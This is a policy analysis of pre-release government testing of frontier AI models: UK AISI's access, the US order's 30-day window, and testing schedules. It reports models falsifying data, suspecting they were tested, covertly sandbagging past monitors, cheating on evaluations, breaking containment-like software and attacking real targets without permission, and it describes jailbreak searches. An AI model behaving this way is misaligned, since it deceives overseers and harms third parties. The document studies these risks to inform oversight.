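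UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. The following week, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested the model "only last week". Taken literally, this means some of the testing happened within days of the launch. The spokesperson did not say when testing began, so it may have started much earlier.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same week without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences and offered it only to selected customers, through "trusted access programs".

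In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the company did not respond to ITPro's request for comment. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic. Its spokesperson said that UK AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of Astra.

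Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. But he argued that the institute's trusted relationships still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to track how fast AI is advancing, because the leading companies' models are often close enough in ability that testing a few gives a fair picture of the rest. But safeguards differ between companies, so a test of OpenAI's filters reveals very little about Anthropic's.

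The European Union was further behind. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks. Other people had been using that model since at least June, and ENISA did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

### The request to let American agencies test first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Kelly's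 report that the two companies might withhold new models from Britain stemmed from this request.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The White House did not respond to either outlet. The British government said that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before the report. He had used the trip to argue that UK AISI should play a leading role in AI safety and regulation.

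It is unclear how new the policy was. Bloomberg called it a change, while the official described an existing practice. The official's account fits the June order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, interpreted that order as giving the US government a preview before any other trusted partner. The official's account could also fit the British test of Astra earlier that month, if American agencies had finished with the model first. If they had not, the White House was applying its policy less consistently than the official suggested.

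The request may also explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied so far, and Butcher wrote that the White House's instruction had prompted the restriction. When Anthropic launched the model, it mentioned coordinating with the US government but did not explain why it had left out UK AISI. The launch came about three weeks before Politico's report, so the request can explain the decision only if the White House contacted Anthropic before the launch.

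Accounts also differ on whether the White House "asked" or "ordered" the companies to hold back. Politico and Bloomberg described a request, and neither reported a legal order. But the administration had restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June, so Anthropic had good reason to take even an informal request seriously.

The White House had a real security argument, because each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak, and American hospitals or utilities could use a head start to fix their systems. But testing in sequence leaves less time for whoever goes second. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, gives American agencies its model 30 days before launch. If they need 20 days, British testers get ten. If they need all 30, the British get none unless Halden delays the release, which neither government's testers can require.

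The order of testing also affects the quality of the results. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's funding, and the two bodies have found flaws together. If UK AISI has to wait until the Americans have finished, it can't help when there is most time to fix a problem. The NSA's role in American testing partly makes up for this, mainly on cyber risks.

The White House soon backed down and restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. According to Butcher's summary, this followed private lobbying by Narayan. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, Rozen reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

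Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. If the request was also the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least five weeks.

### What goodwill can and cannot secure

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it needs the developer's goodwill and, for American models, Washington's consent. In June 2026 a British minister told Parliament that developers respect UK AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The events of September suggest that good work is not enough to keep that access. The White House objected, and at least one of the companies appears to have gone along with it, though nobody reported that Anthropic or OpenAI had lost confidence in the British testers.

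According to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters, the October reversal allows American developers to share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration. This removes an objection to sharing, but does not oblige any company to do so.

There is still a case for relying on goodwill. Lobbying restored access within weeks, far quicker than passing a law. A willing company may also give testers more than a court could easily compel, such as a version without safeguards and engineers who can explain how the model works. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain might not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

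Testers who depend on companies' goodwill may avoid upsetting those companies. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy provides some evidence against this. The institute described its findings on the two OpenAI models as "a floor, not a ceiling" and plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But a company may not mind a report that its model is extremely capable. A better test of the institute's independence would be whether it would announce, just before a launch, that a developer's safeguards did not work.

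The government has a similar problem, because it wants stricter rules for the same companies whose cooperation its testers need, and the companies know it. Narayan, who had lobbied to get the access back, was due to give a speech on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report. He planned to say that AI companies must improve their security and cannot be left to regulate themselves.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to support private British firms that evaluate AI, partly by building on Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which other national institutes already use. This would give the institute useful work even if a developer denied it access. It would not replace early access, because private evaluators also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

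Open-weight models, which UK AISI can download without asking anyone, give a rough idea of what Britain would lose without early access. The institute found that the cyber abilities of two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every American developer stopped cooperating, the institute could still study comparable abilities, but months later and on models that attackers could download too.

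## The 30-day access window in the United States order of June 2026

The 30-day figure in Executive Order 14409 comes from section 3, and many news reports misread it.

### How the process works

Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to set up a process for reviewing models. They were the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks. In the text the White House published, the process has four steps:

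1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing reaches that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
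4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The second and third steps depend on the developer's cooperation. A company that never asks whether its model is covered doesn't break the order.

The order is slightly unclear about who designates a model. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director right after a passage about setting the threshold, so a strict reader could conclude that the director sets the threshold and somebody else may apply it. Law firms have read the sentence more broadly. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes it to mean the director designates individual models.

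Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the order gives the final decision to an intelligence agency, the NSA, instead of a civilian body such as NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role. The NSA is a sensible choice in one respect, because it knows a lot about how attackers break into networks. But it also uses software flaws for its own spying, so it has an interest in what happens to the flaws a model finds.

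### When the 30 days run

Early coverage often made the window sound longer and simpler than it is. Gorge News Center's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) said the order asked companies to give the government 30 days to review models before release, although the article later quoted the exact wording. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reported that companies would share models 30 days before releasing them to the public.

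The order says "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offers the government three days is within its terms. Both descriptions omit "up to". The window also ends before the model goes to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait much longer, so Engadget's description gets the end of the window wrong.

Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 31 March 2027. If it offers the full 30 days, the government gets the model on 1 March. Halden then gives banks and utilities six weeks to find flaws in their own systems, and opens the model to the public on 12 May. But Halden could also give the government a single week and launch publicly the day after the partners get the model. The order allows both schedules:

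| Event | Full window, long partner stage | Short window, short partner stage |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets the model | 1 March | 24 March |
| Trusted partners get the model | 31 March | 31 March |
| Public gets the model | 12 May | 1 April |
| Days from government access to public launch | 72 | 8 |

Neither schedule includes the time the NSA needs to decide whether the model is covered. The 30 days apply only to covered frontier models, so that decision should come first, and the government presumably needs some access to the model to decide. If Halden asked for a decision on 1 February and got it four weeks later, the government would have known about the model for 100 days before the public launch on 12 May.

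The partner stage can be long. Anthropic first released Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 and was still expanding that group, from roughly 50 organisations to 200, on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) therefore warned companies that buy AI services that the delay could exceed 30 days in practice.

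A developer might also skip the partner stage and release a model to everyone at once, as is common with open weights. The order then gives no date from which to count back the 30 days. It doesn't provide for counting back from the public launch, though that would be the natural solution.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. The Next Web reported a concern that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. Gorge News Center wrote that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

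The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model. Engadget reported that some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump and his advisers then settled on a scaled-back order at a small White House meeting, and he signed it in private.

The accounts explain the numbers mainly through politics. Officials concerned with national security feared that advanced models would make cyberattacks much faster, and a long window would have given them more time to prepare. Their opponents in the administration feared that safety reviews would turn into regulation and slow American companies down. Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between these two groups. Those who wanted 14 days presumably shared the worry about delay, and they had an obvious commercial interest in launching sooner. None of this shows that anybody worked out how long the tests take, so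 it would be a mistake to treat 30 days as a technical estimate.

Sources disagree about how strict the draft was. The Next Web called the draft's 90-day review mandatory and wrote that it would have given the government formal authority to evaluate models. But the draft's review was probably voluntary, like the final version's, because Mondaq considers the cut from 90 days to 30 the most significant change, and making a compulsory review optional would presumably have been more significant.

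Some supporters of light regulation had already accepted a short window. In early May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, relayed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before public release, which would have needed no new law. The institute warned that a formal checkpoint would eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. The signed order's window is close in length to the one Ball and Frazier proposed, but the order puts the NSA in the lead, adds a legal label, and gives the government a role in choosing partners.

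### The clause against licensing

The final clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. The clause specifically mentions frontier models, so it also applies to covered models.

Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order as "a voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Just Security argued that the administration would have needed a statute to set up a licensing system lawfully, either an existing one, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new one from Congress. On this view, the clause mostly confirms a limit that already applied.

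The clause also applies only to section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models ten days after the signing. Critics argue that the process has since become a licensing system in practice.

Developers can't enforce the order either, because its general provisions state that it creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials leaked details of a model or kept it for 40 days, the developer would have to rely on a contract or another law.

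### What the order leaves open

The government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered or for returning test results. Suppose Halden asks on 1 February whether its model is covered and has heard nothing by 31 March. Nothing in the order forbids it from releasing the model to its partners anyway, but it would risk antagonising officials who have other powers. If it waits, the government gets a delay that the order never authorised.

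The order also provides no appeal. A company that thinks its model falls below the threshold can't see the full benchmark, and the order names nobody to review the NSA's decision. The company can decline to take part, but its model will still carry a label that may affect how customers and officials treat it.

The order also sets no consequence for a bad test result. If testers find on day 25 that a model can break into hospital networks, they can tell the developer, but the order does not require the developer to add safeguards or wait for a patch before release. Nor does the release date depend on the clearinghouse's progress in getting flaws patched.

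The threshold measures only cyber capability. A model that gave expert help with making a pathogen, or that tended to evade its developer's control, would not be a covered frontier model unless it also had strong hacking skills. CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical risks, so the government may still test a model that falls outside the order, but the 30-day window and the order's process for choosing partners would not apply.

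Another gap, according to Mondaq, is that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Under the order, the partners are expected to include operators of critical infrastructure but are not limited to them. Early access helps companies defend networks and build products, so a bank or software company left off the list could fall behind a competitor on it.

The text also doesn't specify which version of a model the government receives, whether safeguards are on, or whether an upgrade to a covered model needs a new review. The agencies could settle all these points in the framework the order requires them to write.

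### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry would take place the next day, but did not describe the framework's contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). The White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026)).

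The order called for a framework designed "with AI developers", but people quoted anonymously in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting. The companies may still have given their views earlier. The article also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the leading companies could guess most of its contents from their dealings with CAISI and the NSA, but a newcomer could not.

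Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on 3 August, asking it to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their main argument was that customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, if they think a secret process could suddenly cut off an American model.

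Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to release the framework, and that open-source developers had largely been absent from the preview.

Members of Congress from both parties kept pressing the White House on AI oversight. Gold (2026) reported on 24 September, in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, that Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, had called for more oversight and warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids. Two Democratic senators then asked how far industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In a letter, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also urged the administration to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety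 and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

On 13 October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point directly affects Britain, because outsiders can't check whether September's request to let American agencies test first came from a rule in the framework or whether the White House improvised it.

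No outlet appears to have reported the framework's publication by early December. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September does not replace it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary and concerns the companies' own controls and audits.

That could change in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A committee could subpoena the framework, although the administration could resist or hand it over only in a classified setting.

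### Does the framework need to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid designation. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the questions which hacking skills worry the NSA most, and perhaps which American systems are weak. Developers also need assurance that officials won't reveal details of an unreleased product.

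These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. Its paragraph on the framework requires protection for developers' models and intellectual property, but does not require the government to hide its own deadlines, contacts or procedures. The White House may have security reasons it hasn't given, but it is hard to see how publishing a deadline for the NSA's answer would help a hacker.

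De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, with the detailed tests kept secret. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades. They published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer chips, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

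The comparison is imperfect because anyone can measure the length of an encryption key, while a model's measured hacking ability depends partly on the tester's tools and skill. A published capability threshold would either be vague or reveal something about the benchmark. A threshold based on computing power avoids this problem. It is crude, but a first screen only has to show a company whether to contact the government, and De Mooy's approach would do that better than the present system.

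Smaller developers have the most to gain from publication. Semafor noted that a company left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. It would have to decide whether to hand over its most valuable product without knowing how long the review takes or what happens after a bad result. Large companies have the same questions, but they have staff in Washington who can ask about the process.

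Favouritism is harder to assess. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned before the signing that an opaque procedure could let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. He had not seen the final text, though it kept the classified benchmark. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the government approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. It also suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival in which his family had invested.

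These scenarios are hypothetical. The article gives no example of officials choosing a partner for political reasons, and it says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, so unequal treatment of developers is plausible. Secrecy also makes it harder for officials to rebut a false accusation of favouritism, because they can't point to a public rule they followed. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would give them one without revealing how the NSA tests models.

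## How much testing fits in the time available

Testers rarely publish how long they had with a model before its release. The clearest recent figure is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them.

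### Published access periods

The same card includes results from UK AISI, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and from Irregular, a security company. It doesn't say how long they had access, although UK AISI noted that its testing time was limited.

Testing records for other models are even patchier. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said only that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

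Sometimes there was no access period, as with Mythos 5.1. Kelly also cited reports that the institute would have to wait for American testing before it got Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. British ministers never confirmed this wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

| Model | Tester | Days before release | Version tested | Stated limits |
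|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3, of which 2 with visible reasoning | Near-final | Short window; the model often suspected a test |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Not in the card | Not in the card | Limited time; some agent tests unfinished |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Not in the card | Pre-release versions, with and without safeguards | None about time |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Unclear | Pre-release, without the public version's cyber safeguards | Results show minimum abilities |
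| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Unclear | Not the final safeguards | Could not verify the final safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | 0 | None | No access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | UK AISI | Reportedly 0 | None | Reportedly waiting for American tests |

This sample is too small to give a typical figure, but Apollo's results show how a short testing window can weaken a finding. In one simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But at one high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 41% of samples. Given this and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

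UK AISI did not finish testing how well Astra can be monitored, meaning whether people or software watching the model can tell when it misbehaves. The institute completed four short tests but not the ones in which Astra works as an agent on longer tasks. This gap was unfortunate because OpenAI's own tests had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes able to evade monitors when told to. OpenAI released the model before the institute could say how much this mattered in practice.

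### From months to days

Complaints about short testing periods predate these models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

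The Astra tests provide evidence for both sides. Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs in three days, which supports OpenAI's point about automation. But Apollo still didn't think it could draw a firm conclusion from them, so the number of runs did not make up for the lack of time to investigate the results.

Disclosure of testing time has improved since 2025. The Financial Times relied largely on anonymous sources, but OpenAI itself has since reported that Apollo had three days for testing and that UK AISI complained about the time available. Readers can now see that a test was rushed if the developer chooses to disclose it. There is much less evidence that testers get more time.

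### What fills the days

Testers first need somewhere safe to run the model. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted these numbers from the institute's technical paper. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do.

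On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A testing body can do most of this security work before a model arrives, but a set-up that contained one model may not contain the next. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol against software similar to some that it uses to contain its own models. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through only one.

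Question sets and short tasks come next because computers can run and score them with little help. For GPT-5.5, the institute used 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Somebody still has to check what the scores mean. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's sets of biology questions because it refused to answer many of them. Counting the refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%, above OpenAI's 80% warning level. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would show whether its answers score above that level.

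Agent tests take longer because the model has to carry out a whole project, such as breaking into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took five hours. The institute ran 12 attempts. At the median time, these would take about a week one after another, or perhaps a day if they all ran at once.

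Mistakes in setting up a test can add to the time it takes. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser, and the model succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official version's protections, so OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Together, that is 41 hours on one target, more than half of a three-day testing window.

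Attacks on the safeguards depend more on human skill. The institute's experts look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting past a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, reports that finding one took them several hours, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. Several hours would fit in any testing window, but the developer then has to fix the jailbreak, and the testers should try again. OpenAI said it had addressed an issue with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't properly check the final version.

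Developers can also search for jailbreaks automatically, but this takes a lot of work too. One part of OpenAI's search on Astra used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, which would take a thousand such chips more than eight days. Few outside testers could match this, so they are better off looking for what the developer's automated search would miss.

Testers then have to work out whether the model did its best or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag covertly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, software monitoring the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same software caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging if it happened, though these results don't show that Astra sandbags without being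 told to.

Models can also appear more capable than they are by cheating on tests. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To find it, testers have to read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. Testers on an ordinary account may not have complete transcripts. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyber tests.

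Testers spend the last few days writing up their results, though they can tell a developer about a serious problem as soon as they confirm it. They can leave a polished public report for later, but they have to do some checking in the time available because a wrong result could delay a safe model or let a dangerous one through. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after launch because it had configured the test wrongly.

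### Schedules for 3, 14, 30 and 90 days

The table below shows what a testing body might fit into four windows. One is the three days Apollo had with Astra, and the other three come from the American debate over the June order. The second column shows which durations are published and which are assumed. All days are calendar days, counted from when the testers first get the model.

| Work | Basis for the duration | 3 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
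|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure set-up | Assumed | Ready beforehand | Days 1–2 | Days 1–3 | Days 1–3 |
| Question sets and short tasks | Assumed | Day 1 | Days 2–3 | Days 3–5 | Days 3–5 |
| Long agent tasks | Published: 122 attempts in four days | Days 1–2, fewer attempts | Days 3–6 | Days 5–8 | Days 5–8, then longer attempts to day 30 |
| Attacks on safeguards | Partly published: several hours for one jailbreak | Day 2 | Days 3–8 | Days 5–14 | Days 5–30 |
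| Checks for sandbagging and cheating | Assumed | Day 3, small sample | Days 7–11 | Days 9–18 | Days 9–40 |
| Retest of the final version | Agent tasks published: four days; the rest assumed | None | Day 12, spot checks | Days 20–25 | Days 75–80 |
| Laboratory experiment with volunteers | Published: June to August, plus six months to publication | None | None | None | Laboratory work at most |
| Findings to developer and officials | Assumed | Day 3, short note | Days 13–14 | Days 26–30 | Days 81–90 |

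The published durations are rough guides. UK AISI's four days of testing in July covered two cyber challenges, and a full evaluation would include more. Experts also need weekends off, so 30 calendar days give them only about 21 working days, although computers can run tests throughout.

Three days is enough time to discover that a model can do something dangerous, if the tests are ready and the ability is easy to find. A government that gets three days should treat a clean result as very weak evidence of safety, because that is too little time to rule out dangerous abilities.

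Fourteen days allow one proper round of tests. If the testers find a broken safeguard on day 8, the developer has less than a week to repair it, and the testers have hardly any time to check the repair. This is roughly what went wrong with GPT-5.5, however many days UK AISI had.

The 30-day schedule is much more useful than the 14-day one because it leaves time for a second round of testing. But the second round is only possible if the developer supplies the final version by day 20. If that version arrives on day 28, the testers will only have time for spot checks.

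Ninety days are enough to investigate surprises, give models longer on hard tasks and write a new test if the old ones turn out to be too easy, but too few for a full experiment with people. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices did biology work in a laboratory from June to August 2025, and published it in February 2026, about eight months after the experiment began. The laboratory work alone could take up most of a 90-day window.

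Officials could get the results of such a trial before they are published, but recruiting volunteers and preparing a laboratory also take time. Running these trials continuously on models already available makes more sense. Testers can then use quicker tests to judge how much more a new model can do. This is less reliable than running a full trial on the new model, but no developer is likely to hold a release for eight months to allow one.

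### When the Astra findings arrived

In simulated cybersecurity exercises, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects without permission. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, and the institute published its post about Astra on 28 September, 25 days later. At first glance, this gap suggests that the tests were badly timed.

However, OpenAI had this finding much earlier, by launch day at the latest. The system card of 3 September included it, along with the institute's results on monitoring. The card's change log lists edits on 9, 22 and 29 September, but none of them added the institute's tests. The public could therefore also read the main results on launch day.

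The date the institute gained access is harder to establish. The letter to Parliament from Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, did not include it, and neither did the Cabinet Office's remark about testing the model "only last week".

UK AISI designed the test in response to recent cases of models attacking real software projects, and the most serious case in its own July incident was an attack of this kind. If that incident prompted the test, the institute designed it and ran it on Astra in less than six weeks. But designing a test doesn't require access to the model, so this doesn't show how many days the testers had with the model.

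UK AISI is part of a government department, so some British officials had the findings as soon as the testers did. It isn't public when ministers or American agencies saw them. Slightly more is public about GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber, the prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before he made a statement on AI one Monday, and the institute published them the next day. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier. He may have heard about the results before the release, but the report only establishes that he knew about them by that Monday.

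The findings on Astra were also incomplete when OpenAI released the model. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only because it correctly believed its surroundings were simulated. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question on launch day. It noted that in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking harmful action, so Astra's suspicions offered little reassurance.

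A few more weeks might have answered the question or at least narrowed it. They might also have changed very little, since OpenAI already knew the main result and had decided that its safeguards were sufficient. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI was releasing the model to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Anyone who learned of the findings from the card therefore had only days to prepare before access widened.

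### Is testing getting faster?

Testers can automate more of the work than they could in 2023. They can run hundreds of attempts at once and use other models to simulate websites, colleagues or victims, as UK AISI did with Astra. The institute has also released free software that stops a test once its result is precise enough, and a tool that helps people find the important parts of long transcripts. If a window is too short mainly because testers still do routine work by hand, these tools should help a lot.

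Newer models can also finish old tests faster. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra. This saves time, but a test that a model always passes no longer shows how much further its abilities go.

Repeated access probably helps even more, because testers who worked on a developer's last model already have accounts, contacts and some idea of where its safeguards tend to fail. OpenAI makes this argument about the private companies that attack its safeguards before each launch. UK AISI also has standing arrangements with major developers, and de Zoete said it was in daily conversation with them.

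A developer could give testers several versions of a model during training. Testers could find most problems in an early version, then use the final days to look for differences in later ones. Thirty days split this way might be more useful than 30 days in one block, especially if testers spend the last few on the finished model with its safeguards.

Good tests are getting harder to build. UK AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12, so the test went from too hard to too easy within a few releases. No notification window under discussion is long enough to build a replacement, so testing bodies need to have the next test ready before they see the next model.

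Models can also do more if testers let them work for longer. The institute found that raising the usual limits on computing changed both its measurements of what agents could do and its estimate of how fast AI was advancing. A test that stops early may therefore miss a dangerous ability that an attacker with money could find by letting the model keep going. Testers can save days by running 12 attempts at once, but adding computers doesn't shorten a single attempt in which each step depends on the last.

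Automation also helps little with versions that arrive late. If the developer changes a filter two days before launch, testers can automatically rerun their old attacks in that time, but finding new attacks still takes people, and recent safeguards have made that work slower.

Automation has probably cut the time a well-prepared team with good access needs for a standard round of tests to a week or two. It has done less to speed up the investigation of surprising results, such as finding out whether Astra attacked because it had detected that the targets were fake. A fixed 30-day window could cover the standard round and one retest. Testers would need a way to ask for more time for anything beyond that.

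## Warning defenders and reaching a decision before release

In the 30-day schedule above, testers hand over their findings between days 26 and 30. The government then still has to protect the people and systems that the model could harm, and decide whether to ask the developer for changes or a delay.

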